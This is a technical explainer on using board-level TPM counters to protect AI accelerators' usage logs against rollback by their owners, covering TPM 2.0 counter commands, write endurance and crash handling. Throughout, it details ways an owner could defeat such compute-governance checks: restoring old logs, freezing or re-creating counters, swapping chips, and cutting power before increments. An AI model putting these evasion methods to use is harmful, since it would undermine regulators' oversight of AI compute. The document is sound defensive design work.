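# Discrete TPMs and board-level secure elements as external counters for AI accelerators

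## Why an accelerator's usage log needs a counter outside the chip

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor, for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Several proposals for governing AI would have each accelerator log its own use, so that a regulator, an auditor or the other party to a treaty could later check how much computing its owner did. The log has to survive a power cut, so in practice it is stored in flash memory or on a disk, where the owner can copy it and later overwrite it with the old copy. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up and that survives loss of power. For accelerators, the counter would probably sit in a second chip on the same circuit board.

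All of this is still at the proposal stage. Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and put on-chip metering among those that still need research and development, citing a lack of working prototypes.

### How a rollback works

Suppose an accelerator adds an entry to its log after every hour of work and signs the log with a private key that never leaves the chip. After 1,000 hours, the owner copies the signed log to another disk. The accelerator works for another 500 hours, bringing the log to 1,500 entries. The owner then switches the machine off, overwrites the log with the copy and switches it back on. The accelerator reads a 1,000-hour log with its own valid signature and continues from hour 1,001. This is called a rollback, which means restoring an older, validly signed or encrypted state so that later events disappear from the record.

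An old usage log that the owner restores still passes the signature check, because the accelerator did sign it. Encryption would not help either, since the owner can copy the file without reading it and the old ciphertext still decrypts under the same key. Petrie (2024) encountered the same problem with licences in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. In that design, an accelerator works only while it holds a signed licence for a set number of clock cycles, and it records the licences it has used. Signing the record prevents simple edits, but an owner who reloads last month's record can reuse last month's licence.

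The accelerator has no evidence that the log is the latest one, and that evidence has to come from somewhere the owner cannot reset to an earlier state. For public logs, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) relies on parties other than the log's operator, such as readers who compare what they saw or independent witnesses. An inspector who had seen the log at hour 1,400 would catch the rollback above, but one whose last visit was at hour 900 would find 1,000 hours and have no reason to object. In Petrie's alternative, the accelerator sends the regulator a request containing fresh random data at every boot and waits for a signed reply. This works, but it makes every restart depend on somebody outside the data centre.

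A counter on the board provides a local way to detect that the owner has replaced the usage log with an older copy. If the accelerator raises the counter with each hourly entry and writes the new value into the signed log, the older copy might end at 1,000 while the counter reads 1,500. The owner has no command that lowers the counter. The difference between the two values is the number of missing entries, but it doesn't reveal what they contained.

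### Why designers turn to a second chip

Makers of large logic chips mostly cannot put the counter on the same piece of silicon. In Electronic Design's *How Embedded Memory Will Drive an Emerging Technology to Success* (2022), the analyst Jim Handy explains that nobody has found an inexpensive way to make NOR flash, the rewritable memory that smaller chips embed, on FinFET processes (those with fin-shaped transistors), so it stops at the 28-nanometre generation. Leading accelerators are made on far finer processes. This may change, since TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) reports 16-nanometre FinFET automotive chips with embedded magnetic memory.

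Advanced chips have fuses that they can burn once and never restore. A row of fuses can serve as a counter, but it runs out quickly. Petrie guesses that an accelerator might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If the chip burned one per hour, a hundred would last just over four days.

The best-known chip that could hold the counter instead is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised security component that stores keys, measurements of a computer's software and small protected values, including counters. A discrete TPM is a separate chip that the processor reaches over a bus (a set of signal wires) on the circuit board. *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, ranks the discrete TPM highest for security among the types of TPM because makers design and evaluate it to resist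 tampering. That ranking applies to the chip, not to the exposed bus, which *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) calls the discrete TPM's central vulnerability.

A firmware TPM, which runs as software in a processor's security core, doesn't remove the need for a second chip, because it has the same problem as the accelerator and needs an external counter itself. According to Werling and colleagues, the firmware TPMs of AMD, Intel and Microsoft have no dedicated on-chip memory for their persistent state and store it encrypted in flash on the board. An attacker can copy the encrypted state and restore it later. The researchers did this on two AMD desktops and reset the TPM's record of failed PIN attempts.

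A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that holds keys and counters and answers a fixed set of commands. Bank cards contain one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses closely related components called trusted compute modules. It counts their small size as an advantage, because a simple component tends to have fewer flaws and engineers have a better chance of proving its design correct. Some flash chips also contain protected counters, which newer PCs use to guard the state of firmware TPMs. Here, "counter chip" means whichever separate chip holds the accelerator's counter.

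### The owner as the attacker

The adversary is the accelerator's owner, who has the hardware for years, controls its power, can run any software on the host computer and may have a state's budget. O'Gara and colleagues note that this is unusual, because much work on chip security protects users' secrets from other people, while monitoring treats the users themselves as possible attackers. They add that existing monotonic counters were designed for other threat models, and that a counter used in AI governance would be a far more tempting target. They want rigorous testing before anyone relies on one.

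Most TPM protections were designed for stolen laptops. Microsoft's *BitLocker Countermeasures*, which covers the disk encryption built into Windows, describes the threat as unauthorised access to data on a lost or stolen computer. The thief has the machine but not the PIN, has no access to it before the theft, and wants to read the data. An accelerator's owner has every password, can tamper with it from the day of delivery, and can practise on spare boards. The owner doesn't need to learn a secret, only to keep a number low or make it look low. A chip's good record of keeping keys from thieves is therefore weak evidence that its counter will be reliable when the attacker is the accelerator's owner.

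How much resistance is enough depends on who the owner is. Ansari sorts them into three tiers:

- Commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting would mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak firmware checks.
- Well-resourced non-state groups could manage selective physical attacks, including disturbances of the power supply aimed at the counter of a usage allowance.
- Nation states can open chips and edit circuits, although Ansari thinks it economically implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during manufacture.

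Ansari concludes that the hardware should make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two groups and leave detectable evidence if the third cheats, much as nuclear inspection does. This is sensible for circuits inside an accelerator but less reassuring for a counter in a separate chip. An ordinary electronics workshop can reach the solder joints and wires between two chips, and once it has learned to alter one board, it can alter many more.

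### What O'Gara and colleagues ask of a counter

O'Gara and colleagues see two main uses for monotonic counters on AI chips. In metering, the counter holds a total that only grows, such as the number of arithmetic operations the chip has ever performed, and the chip shuts down or requires a new licence when the total reaches a limit. In licensing, each licence carries a sequence number, and comparing it with the counter reveals whether the owner is trying to activate a licence twice or out of order. Honest owners would also benefit from rewritable memory that outsiders cannot write to, because without it, Petrie's minimal design loses the unused part of a licence whenever the accelerator loses power.

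An accelerator performs operations far faster than any flash memory can record them, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that frequent writing wears flash out. So the meter has to keep its running total in SRAM, fast memory that loses its contents without power, and copy it to flash from time to time. The owner controls the power switch, and cutting the power erases the count of any work done since the last copy.

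They describe a few ways to preserve the total when the power fails. A capacitor can store enough charge to keep the circuit running while it copies the total to flash. Without a capacitor, the chip can write every increment to flash, which suits only quantities that change slowly, or it can round the total up by a fixed amount at each boot. As a compromise, they propose saving at regular intervals, for instance once an hour, and using a capacitor for power cuts. For quantities that rise rarely and stay small, such as licence activations, they suggest burning fuses one after another.

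Saving the count every hour takes 8,760 writes a year, or about 26,000 over an accelerator's assumed three-year working life. Whether a given chip can handle that depends on its write endurance. With hourly saves and no other precaution, an owner could hide nearly all of the accelerator's work by cutting the power at minute 59 every time, and the only drawback would be the restarts. A capacitor that powers a final save closes this gap if the owner cannot remove or drain it, but that is hard to ensure when the owner has the board. Rounding up to the next full hour needs no extra part, though it adds up to an hour of unused time to an honest owner's log at each restart. For hardware that runs for weeks at a stretch, rounding up seems the better choice.

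### The minimal scheme

A log can be long, and a counter chip stores very little, so the scheme works with a summary. Let *H* be a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. If *eₙ* is the newest log entry, the accelerator computes

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)*

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The result *hₙ* is the log head, a single hash that commits to every entry so far, because a change to any earlier entry would change it. Saving the log then takes three steps, and checking it takes one more:

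1. The accelerator hashes the new entry into the log head.
2. It orders the counter chip to raise the counter, and reads back the new value *c*.
3. It signs the log head and *c* together, and writes the log and the signature to ordinary storage.
4. At the next boot it recomputes the head from the stored log, checks the signature, asks the counter chip for its current value and compares that value with *c*.

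If the two numbers are equal, the log is the latest one. In the example above, they are 1,000 and 1,500, so the log has clearly been rolled back.

The accelerator must raise the counter before it signs each log, so that no two signed logs carry the same value. If it signed a log marked 1,001 first, the owner could cut the power while the counter still read 1,000. The owner could then restart from the older log, obtain a different signed log also marked 1,001, and keep whichever looked better.

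With this order, a power failure after the counter goes up but before the new log reaches storage leaves the counter one ahead, exactly as a rollback of one entry would. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) criticizes trusted counters in general because the protected program cannot tell a crash from an attack and may report an honest server as an attacker. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a strict rule for a key-management service called PALÆMON. The service exits at startup unless its database version equals the counter. It then raises the counter once, before it accepts any request, and the database version must match the new value before the next start. This greatly reduces the number of counter writes, but if the service crashes before the database version is updated, the two numbers remain unequal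 and the service cannot restart by itself.

When the log is behind the external counter, it seems better to let the accelerator start and have it record each missing count as a full hour of use, again rounding up. The owner then saves no hours by cutting the power, though the log still loses whatever it would have recorded about the work done in those hours. Refusing to start would leave an honest owner without the accelerator after a badly timed power failure, while ignoring a gap of one count would let a dishonest owner drop the latest hour, restart, and do the same an hour later.

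Even when every step works, the scheme proves only that a log is the latest one, not that it is accurate. If the owner has tampered with the meter that feeds the log, the accelerator will protect a false total. O'Gara and colleagues note the same limit in trusted compute modules, whose output is only as reliable as their input.

The comparison at boot also depends on four things outside the log. The counter must never go down or wrap around to zero, whoever issues the commands. Its write budget must cover every save over the accelerator's life; otherwise, saves must be less frequent, and each power cut puts more work at risk. The channel between the two chips must be protected, since a device on the wires could otherwise report 1,000 when the counter stands at 1,500, or block the commands that raise it. Finally, the accelerator must accept only one specific counter chip, so engineers pair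 the two, usually at the factory. Without pairing, the owner in the example could buy another chip of the same model, raise its counter to 1,000, solder it in place of the original and restore the old log.

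## How a TPM 2.0 counter works

A TPM keeps each counter in an NV index, a named slot in its non-volatile memory. One library specification sets the rules for these slots on every TPM 2.0. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. That version adds cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, as the group announced in *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). The commands volume of version 184, released a year earlier, is Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), which covers a counter from creation to deletion. The group also publishes *Errata for TPM Library Specification 2.0* for both versions, which an engineer should check before relying on the exact wording of a rule.

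### From definition to deletion

Under version 184, setting up a counter starts with the command TPM2_NV_DefineSpace, which reserves a slot and fixes its attributes. A counter always takes eight bytes (64 bits), so at a million increments per second it would take more than 580,000 years to wrap around to zero.

The attributes also determine who may read the counter and who may raise it. For each operation, the creator allows at least one of four kinds of authorisation: the slot's password, the slot's policy (a set of conditions the caller must meet), the TPM owner's authorisation, or the platform's authorisation. Platform authorisation is meant for the machine's manufacturer and boot firmware. The TPM's "owner" is whoever administers the TPM, which in a data centre would normally be the accelerator's owner.

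A newly defined counter has no value, and the TPM returns an error if anyone tries to read it. The first TPM2_NV_Increment command gives it a starting value, and each later increment adds 1. The ordinary write command, TPM2_NV_Write, fails on a counter, so nobody can set it to a chosen number. The Trusted Computing Group also forbids giving a counter the attribute that marks a slot as unwritten after a restart.

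The TPM's reply to an increment command contains only a result code, so the accelerator has to send a separate TPM2_NV_Read command to learn the new value. If no reply arrives, the accelerator should read the counter before trying again, because the TPM may have incremented it before the reply was lost. Retrying without this check could raise the counter twice for one log entry and would add wear to the memory.

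An owner who cannot lower the counter may still try to freeze it. The Trusted Computing Group's *NV Increment* (2014), the reference code for an earlier version, lists a locked slot as one reason an increment can fail. GLOBALLOCK, one of the attributes that permit such locks, lets the TPM's owner block further increments even if the platform created the counter. If the accelerator ignored the error and kept signing logs with the frozen value, all those logs would match the counter, and the owner could pick any of them. A designer should leave the locking attributes off, and the accelerator should treat a failed increment as a failed save.

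Deletion normally takes one command, TPM2_NV_UndefineSpace. The authorisation it needs depends on who created the counter:

| Step | Counter created by the TPM's owner | Counter created by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Owner authorisation | Platform authorisation |
| Increment | Whatever the slot's write attributes allow | Same |
| Read | Whatever the slot's read attributes allow | Same |
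| Obtain a signed reading | Read authorisation, plus authorisation to use the signing key | Same |
| Delete | Owner or platform authorisation | Platform authorisation, plus the slot's policy if the creator required it |
| Clear the whole TPM | The counter disappears | The counter stays |

### Why deleting a counter does not reset it

Suppose the log and the counter both stand at 1,500, and the owner has kept a copy of the log from hour 1,000. If new counters started at 1, the owner could delete the old counter, create another in the same slot, increment it 1,000 times and restore the copy. The log and the counter would match again, so the accelerator would not detect the rollback.

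The Trusted Computing Group specification blocks this at the first increment, when the TPM must start the new counter above any value that a counter with the same Name has had over the TPM's lifetime. The Name is an identifier computed from the slot's public description, including its attributes. The re-created counter therefore starts at 1,501 or higher, which leaves the restored log at least 501 entries short and even the newest log at least one entry short.

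The book chapter *NV Indexes* describes a broader rule, in which a new counter starts from the largest value that any counter on the TPM has ever had. The group's reference code follows a rule between the two, storing the largest count of any deleted counter and starting new ones above it. A note in the specification also allows manufacturers to include existing counters when finding that largest count.

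The difference matters on a TPM with two counters. Say counter A belongs to the usage log and stands at 1,500, while counter B does some unrelated job and stands at 200, and nobody has deleted a counter before. The table gives the value after the first increment if the owner deletes and re-creates just one of them:

| Deleted and re-created | Minimum under version 184 | Reference code | Highest value of any counter |
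|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the same Name | At least 1,501 | 1,501 | 1,501 |
| B, with the same Name | At least 201 | 201 | 1,501 |
| A, with changed attributes | No minimum | 1,501 | 1,501 |

All three versions protect counter A if it comes back with the same Name. They differ over a counter that comes back with changed attributes, because its Name changes too. A manufacturer that implemented only the minimum could let that counter start at 1 without breaking the rule. It isn't clear that any manufacturer does this, but the accelerator can guard against it by storing its counter's Name and rejecting a counter with any other Name, even one in the same slot. Reading the Name doesn't require a password. The factory should record the Name after the first increment, because that increment sets an attribute marking the slot as written, which changes the Name.

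The accelerator also needs a rule for a missing counter. If its software then creates a new counter and starts an empty log, as it might on first use, the owner can erase the whole history by deleting the counter. Only the factory should be able to set up a counter.

### What clearing the TPM removes

The command TPM2_Clear prepares a TPM for a new owner. It deletes every slot the previous owner created, including counters, and removes the keys in the owner's part of the TPM. It doesn't delete counters that the platform created. The starting-value rule covers the TPM's whole lifetime, so clearing shouldn't let a re-created counter start lower either.

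Google's ChromeOS project offers an example of a counter that would not survive. In December 2021, a developer changed the project's TPM code because new features in coreboot, an open-source boot firmware, needed the increment command. The change, Chromium's *Enable counter increment support* (2021), records the test that went with it. The developer set an option that asks for a clear of the TPM's owner, rebooted, and then tried to define a slot with this command:

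`tpmc def 0x100e 0x8 0x40014`

The first number identifies the slot, and the second is its size, eight bytes. The third, 0x40014, is a set of switches that make the slot a counter and let anyone with the slot's password read and raise it. The switch for a platform-created slot is off, so the counter belongs to the TPM's owner, who can delete it, and clearing the TPM would remove it. The switches for locking the slot and for keeping the count in volatile memory are also off.

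This was a developer's test, and the settings are reasonable for a laptop. They would be a poor choice for an accelerator, because its owner could remove the counter with the same option and a reboot. The change also shows that a designer can't assume every TPM 2.0 supports counters. The Trusted Computing Group lets implementations omit the increment command, and those that do must refuse to define a counter.

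A counter created by the platform is safer only as long as the owner does not hold the platform's authorisation. Someone who can replace the boot firmware may well obtain it. The specification addresses this case with a further attribute, POLICY_DELETE. Setting it makes the normal deletion command fail, and the special command requires both platform authorisation and a policy that expressly permits deletion. The group notes that a platform may create slots that nobody can delete, because nobody can satisfy their policy.

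An undeletable counter seems the right choice here. Its main drawback is that factory mistakes are permanent. The holder of platform authorisation can still switch off access to all platform-created slots at once. That doesn't change the count, but the accelerator has to stop logging, and presumably stop working, until the counter is reachable again.

### Orderly counters

The TPM writes an ordinary counter to non-volatile memory at each increment. For counts that change often, the specification offers an "orderly" counter, which keeps its current value in volatile memory between saves. The TPM saves this value to non-volatile memory at an orderly shutdown, when the computer warns the TPM before the power goes off, and whenever it differs from the saved value by a set amount. That amount, MAX_ORDERLY_COUNT, depends on the TPM.

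Take a TPM where the limit is 255. The last saved value is 1,280 and the accelerator has since added 220, so the counter reads 1,500. Then the power fails without warning. The TPM still has 1,280 in non-volatile memory, but the 220 are gone. If it resumed from 1,280, the counter would have gone down, and a log of 1,280 entries would pass as current. Instead, the TPM sets the lowest eight bits of the saved number to one:

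*1,280 OR 255 = 1,535*

No count since the last save could have been higher than this, so the new value can't be lower than any the TPM has already reported. However, the counter jumps by 35 counts that don't correspond to actual increments. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same precaution for AI chips, where a usage meter is rounded up at each boot.

Whether the jump is tolerable depends on how much time one count represents. If the accelerator saves hourly and treats each missing count as an hour of use, one power failure could add up to 255 hours, or more than ten days, to an honest owner's log. With a count every 14 seconds, the same TPM would save about once an hour, and a failure would add less than an hour. The log would gain a protected entry every 14 seconds with about as many memory writes as an ordinary counter saved hourly. This seems worthwhile if the accelerator has time for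 so many commands and the TPM accepts them at that pace.

The accelerator must count the whole jump as use, even after a genuine power failure. In the example, the owner could cut the power at 1,500 and restore a log that ends at 1,290. The counter would then read 1,535, as it would if the power had failed at 1,290. If the accelerator ignored any gap of up to 255, the owner could erase 210 entries without those entries counting as use. Counting the whole gap includes them in the total, though their contents are still lost.

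### Signed readings

Whoever passes on a plain counter reading could change it. The command TPM2_NV_Certify produces a signed reading that an outsider can check. The verifier, such as an auditor, sends a nonce, which is a fresh random value. The TPM then signs a block of data containing the nonce, the counter's Name and its current value, using a key the caller selects.

The verifier then checks the signature to see which key signed the reading, the Name to confirm that the value comes from the right counter, and the nonce to confirm that the TPM signed the reading after the verifier asked for it. An owner who saved a signed reading of 1,000 last year cannot pass it off as current, because it contains last year's nonce.

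If the accelerator is running, it is better for an auditor to obtain the signed counter reading before the log. In the reverse order, the counter may be one ahead of the log simply because the accelerator saved an entry between the two requests. If the auditor first obtains a reading of 1,500, a complete log obtained afterwards will contain a value of at least 1,500, and a log whose highest value is below 1,500 is missing entries.

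A signature identifies one TPM only if the key exists nowhere else. Verifiers usually establish this through a certificate that the manufacturer issues for the TPM's endorsement key, a built-in key that identifies the chip. The TPM derives this key from an internal endorsement seed. Clearing the TPM leaves that seed in place, so the TPM can recreate an identical signing key from it. A clear does replace the owner's storage seed, so a signing key derived from that seed is permanently lost. The platform can also replace the endorsement seed, after which the old certificates no longer match the chip's keys. Trusted Computing Group advises extreme caution with the command that does this. A verifier should treat a TPM whose certificate no longer matches its keys as a different TPM.

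If the caller selects no signing key, the TPM returns the same block of data with an empty signature, which verification software must reject. The software must also handle the case where the caller asks for zero bytes from position zero, because the block then contains a hash of the counter's value instead of the value itself.

The accelerator could also use signed readings at boot, supplying its own nonce. If it shares a secret key with the TPM, the two can instead protect ordinary reads and increments with an HMAC, which takes less computation. An auditor shares no secret with the TPM and so needs the signature. Neither the nonce nor the signature shows that the TPM is on the same board as the accelerator, so pairing has to establish that.

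### When the power fails between the log and the counter

The log and the counter are in different chips, and no single write can update both. A power failure can always fall between the two updates, whichever comes first. Suppose that both stand at 1,000 and the accelerator is about to save another hour:

| Order | Log after the failure | Counter after the failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
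| Counter first, then log | 1,000 | 1,001 | The newest entry is lost |
| Log first, then counter | 1,001 | 1,000 | Nothing is lost, but the owner can replay the old log |

The accelerator can write the log before incrementing the counter because an ordinary TPM counter rises by exactly one, so it can predict the next value and sign it in advance. If a failure occurs between the two steps, the accelerator later finds a log with its own signature that is one ahead of the counter. It then sends the missing increment and continues with a complete record. This order would be better for a database with an honest operator.

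The design fails because it assumes that power cuts are accidents, and an accelerator's owner can cause one deliberately. The owner lets the accelerator work for an hour and write its log, cuts the power before the increment, and throws the new log away. The old log and the counter both read 1,000, so the accelerator accepts the log. The owner could repeat this every hour for a year while both numbers stay at 1,000, unless the accelerator counts each restart as usage.

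An orderly counter doesn't solve this, because the owner controls the computer that sends the TPM its shutdown command. A sudden power loss makes the counter jump ahead of the old log, but after an orderly shutdown it comes back at 1,000 and the old log still matches.

Raising the counter first, as in the minimal scheme, prevents the replay but can lose the entry. A failure during a write could also damage the log file, so the accelerator should keep the previous copy until the new one is complete. Otherwise, an honest owner might lose the whole log rather than one entry.

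The accelerator can also record each hour before the work starts. It raises the counter, signs and stores an entry for the coming hour, and then begins. PALÆMON, the key-management service, similarly raises its counter before accepting requests. If the power fails between the increment and the write, no work has gone unrecorded, but an honest owner loses one hour that the accelerator never used. If the power fails later, or the owner cuts it at minute 59, the log already includes the full hour and lacks only the details that the accelerator would have added at the end. This still takes only one increment per hour.

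## How fast and how often a counter can be written

If the counter is incremented hourly, each power cut puts up to an hour of work at risk. How short the interval can be depends on how long an increment takes, how many increments the TPM accepts in a given time, and how many writes its memory can take before wearing out, which is by far the tightest limit.

### The time one increment takes

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that protects a program's saved state against rollback. In its tests, a write to a TPM's non-volatile memory took 33.9 to 82.4 milliseconds and a read took 9.8 to 14.8 milliseconds. The system uses ordinary writes instead of the TPM's own counters, partly because the specification at the time required a TPM to sustain only one increment every five seconds.

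Later papers differ by a factor of four on the speed of a TPM counter. *Trust Management as a Service* gives about ten increments a second, or 100 milliseconds each. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), which describes another rollback-protection system, gives about 25 milliseconds per write. Both repeat an endurance range of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes, and *CRISP* cites *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) for its TPM figures.

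Strackx and Piessens timed an increment at 95.99 milliseconds, which agrees with ten increments a second. The commands they timed at about 24 milliseconds did other things, such as updating the TPM's record of software measurements or opening a session, so the 25-millisecond figure looks like the timing of the wrong command. It is also shorter than any write that Parno and colleagues measured, so 100 milliseconds is the safer planning figure.

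| Source | Speed | Endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Parno and colleagues, 2011 | 33.9–82.4 ms per ordinary write (measured) | About 100,000 writes (expected, not tested) |
| Strackx and Piessens, 2016 | 95.99 ms per increment (measured) | 300,000 to 1.4 million writes, as later papers cite it |
| *Trust Management as a Service*, 2020 | About 10 increments a second (repeated) | 300,000 to 1.4 million writes (repeated) |
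| Hartono and colleagues, 2024 | About 25 ms per write (repeated, probably wrong) | 300,000 to 1.4 million writes (repeated) |

The timings are at least ten years old, and the two later papers repeat figures without naming a TPM model. A current TPM may be faster or slower, so a designer would have to measure the chosen one. The difference hardly matters for a usage log, because an increment and a read together take about 110 milliseconds. An accelerator that saved every ten minutes would spend about 0.02% of its time on them.

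### The rate a TPM accepts

A TPM that can finish an increment in a tenth of a second may still not allow ten in a row. Under the TPM 2.0 specification, a TPM can reject a command with the response code TPM_RC_NV_RATE when writes are frequent enough that they could damage its memory. The code is a warning, and the caller can send the command again later. The rate that triggers it depends on the manufacturer.

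The refusal protects the memory, but it also lets the owner interfere. If a TPM applies one limit to all its slots, the owner could create a slot and write to it constantly, so that the TPM keeps refusing the accelerator's increments. Any work the accelerator did in the meantime would go unrecorded. Hartono and colleagues consider a similar attack, in which someone delays the counter to prolong the period when recent data is unprotected. Their program stops if an increment takes longer than a set time, and an accelerator could do the same.

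Rate limits alone don't make the memory last. At one write every five seconds, 300,000 writes are gone in 17 days.

### The write budget

Suppose an accelerator should last five years, rather than the three assumed earlier, and has a TPM to itself. Five years is about 158 million seconds. Dividing by the number of writes the memory can bear gives the shortest interval between saves:

*interval = service life ÷ write endurance*

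For 300,000 writes, that is 526 seconds, or 8.8 minutes. The table also shows how many operations the accelerator performs in one interval, assuming a round 10¹⁵ a second, and how long the memory would last at faster write rates. The bottom row is for a type of microcontroller flash discussed below.

| Write endurance | Shortest interval over five years | Operations in one interval | Life at one write a second | Life at ten writes a second |
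|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 1.9 minutes | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 16 days | 39 hours |
| 300,000 | 8.8 minutes | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 days | 8.3 hours |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

Planning for 1.4 million writes would be unwise, because the range starts at 300,000 for whichever chips the original figure covers, and among thousands of accelerators some TPMs will wear out sooner than others. Hourly saves take about 44,000 writes in five years, less than half of even the 100,000 that Parno and colleagues expected.

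An orderly counter reduces writes to non-volatile memory by keeping recent increments in volatile memory. Hartono and colleagues let many updates share a single increment, and in one of their tests each batch held an average of 206 requests to save data to disk. They also tried waiting at least 100 milliseconds between increments to reduce wear on the counter. At that pace, the flash-based counter they simulated would take more than 13 years to reach the limit they give for it, 2³² − 1 writes. A TPM would last 39 hours at best.

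Parno and colleagues went further by writing to the TPM's non-volatile memory only twice per boot. At that rate, 100,000 writes allow 50,000 boots, and their estimated lifetime of more than 136 years corresponds to roughly one boot a day. However, the design needs an uninterruptible power supply, because it can recover from an operating system crash but not from a sudden loss of power. An accelerator's owner can unplug the supply at any time, and an honest owner whose supply failed might be left with a log that the accelerator no longer accepts.

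### Hiding work in the gap between saves

Batching leaves the newest updates unprotected until the next increment. In the system that Hartono and colleagues describe, the wait is about 40 milliseconds. If an accelerator's TPM had to spread 300,000 writes over five years, the wait would be 8.8 minutes, about 13,000 times as long.

If the accelerator records its work at the end of each interval, an owner who cuts the power just before every increment hides about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations each time. That is a small amount for such a chip, but the owner can repeat it all day. If a restart takes five minutes, the owner gets 8.8 minutes of unrecorded work out of every 13.8. That is about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day per accelerator, or 64% of what it could do without interruption, and the log and the counter do not advance. The owner only has to save the results to disk before each cut.

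The owner gains less from the trick when the interval is shorter. At 1.9 minutes, restarts would take up most of the time and leave the owner with only 27% of normal output. But an interval that short requires the most durable memory in the range, and 27% of a large data centre's output is still a lot of computing.

Hartono and colleagues close the gap differently. Their program can wait for the counter to catch up before it releases any output. An attacker who rolls the system back then gains nothing over an ordinary crash, because nobody outside the system has received the results of the lost work. An accelerator could likewise hold back its results until the next increment. This could work for a job that runs on one chip and delivers its answer at the end. In large-scale training, however, accelerators exchange intermediate results constantly and could not wait 8.8 minutes for each other's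 results.

### Charging before the work starts

A simpler method is to record each interval in advance, as the accelerator described earlier does with each hour of work. Once the entry is stored, the accelerator sets an allowance for one interval in volatile memory. When the allowance is nearly used up, it records the next interval. If that write fails, the accelerator halts work when the allowance runs out.

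If the owner in the previous example cuts the power at the end of every interval, the log will contain 104 intervals after a day, covering all the work the accelerator did. If the owner cuts the power earlier in an interval, the log will still count the full 8.8 minutes, even though the accelerator ran for less time.

The allowance must not survive a power cut in storage that the owner can copy. Otherwise the owner could repeatedly restore an unused allowance, which would recreate the original rollback problem.

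It also seems better to measure the allowance in operations than in minutes. If an accelerator increments the counter once for each block of 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, it writes less often when it is partly idle, and idle time doesn't use up the owner's allowance. Running at full speed for five years without interruption would take about 316,000 increments, slightly more than the 300,000 allowed for, so the designer should choose a somewhat larger block.

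Counting operations before they run also lets the accelerator write to the counter less often. A longer interval between writes then hides no operations from the total, whereas it would let the owner hide more work if the accelerator recorded it afterwards. The longer interval does make the log coarser, and a crash loses more operations that were counted but not yet run. If the designer accepts those drawbacks, an interval of an hour stays well within the write endurance of an ordinary TPM.

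### What honest crashes cost

Machines also lose power by accident, and an honest owner then pays for work the accelerator never did. If crashes happen at random moments, each wastes half an interval on average. Over five years, the cost would be:

| Interval | One crash a week | One crash a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 minutes | 19 hours (0.04%) | 133 hours (0.3%) |
| 1 hour | 130 hours (0.3%) | 913 hours (2.1%) |

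An accelerator that crashes every day has bigger problems than its usage log, so for most owners the loss would be well below 1%.

The owner need not lose anything in a planned shutdown. Before the power goes off, the accelerator can stop work, cancel the rest of its allowance, raise the counter once more and sign a corrected entry with the amount it really used. The correction is safe because raising the counter makes the uncorrected log out of date. This takes one extra write per shutdown. If the power fails after the counter is raised but before the corrected log is saved, the accelerator will find a missing count at the next boot and count another interval as used, so an honest owner can lose at most about two intervals.

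If a regulator also refunded owners for crashes, the original problem would return, because the accelerator can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate power cut. An owner could run each interval almost to its end, cut the power, and claim that the work was lost. If honest owners' losses matter, raising every owner's limit by a fixed percentage would be better, because owners couldn't increase that percentage by reporting more crashes.

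Charging for an unfinished interval is still much milder than refusing to restart, as PALÆMON can do after a crash. The program by Hartono and colleagues can also refuse to restart, and its operator must then either restore the correct files or remove the existing ones and start over with a new counter.

### When the memory wears out

How much of its range a counter has left does not show how worn it is, since a 64-bit counter has used almost none of its range after 300,000 increments. Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security software for small Arm processors, offers protected storage and uses counters in the processor's built-in flash to detect rollbacks. In September 2022, its developers discussed what would happen if these counters failed, in a mailing list thread titled *Failure mode of protected storage with faulty NV counters?*

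Jeremy Herbert, who was developing a device with the software, pointed out that the chip maker Nordic guarantees only 10,000 cycles for each page of that flash. Because the counters probably share a page, a write to any of them uses up a cycle for all. At one write an hour, the guaranteed cycles would run out in about 14 months. Storing the data itself in more durable memory wouldn't help. In Herbert's example, an external flash chip that could take 100,000 writes would still lose its rollback protection after 10,000, when the internal flash could no longer store the counter correctly.

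Herbert expected a worn page to get stuck at one value, probably zero. The project's template code didn't check whether a new counter value had reached the flash. If the flash driver reported success, the software would keep using a counter that no longer changed, and old data would match it as well as new data. This is called failing open, because the device keeps running without its protection after a part breaks, instead of stopping (failing closed).

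Sherry Zhang, an Arm engineer, responded with a patch that checks whether the counter was written successfully, so that the software can detect wear. Anton, another participant, suggested that a device could also enter a permanently decommissioned state when it detects that its storage is no longer reliable, but thought the best response would probably depend on the use.

The thread also shows that a worn counter can weaken encryption as well as rollback protection. The default encryption for protected storage, AES-GCM, becomes unsafe if the same key and nonce encrypt two different pieces of data. The software stores its latest nonce next to the data, so someone who restores an old copy of the storage also restores an old nonce. Unless a working counter let the software reject the copy, it would reuse the nonce, and the encryption could fail. Herbert proposed a related cipher, AES-GCM-SIV,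 that tolerates repeated nonces. An accelerator that encrypts its log would be better off with such a cipher, because a broken counter would then remove only the rollback protection.

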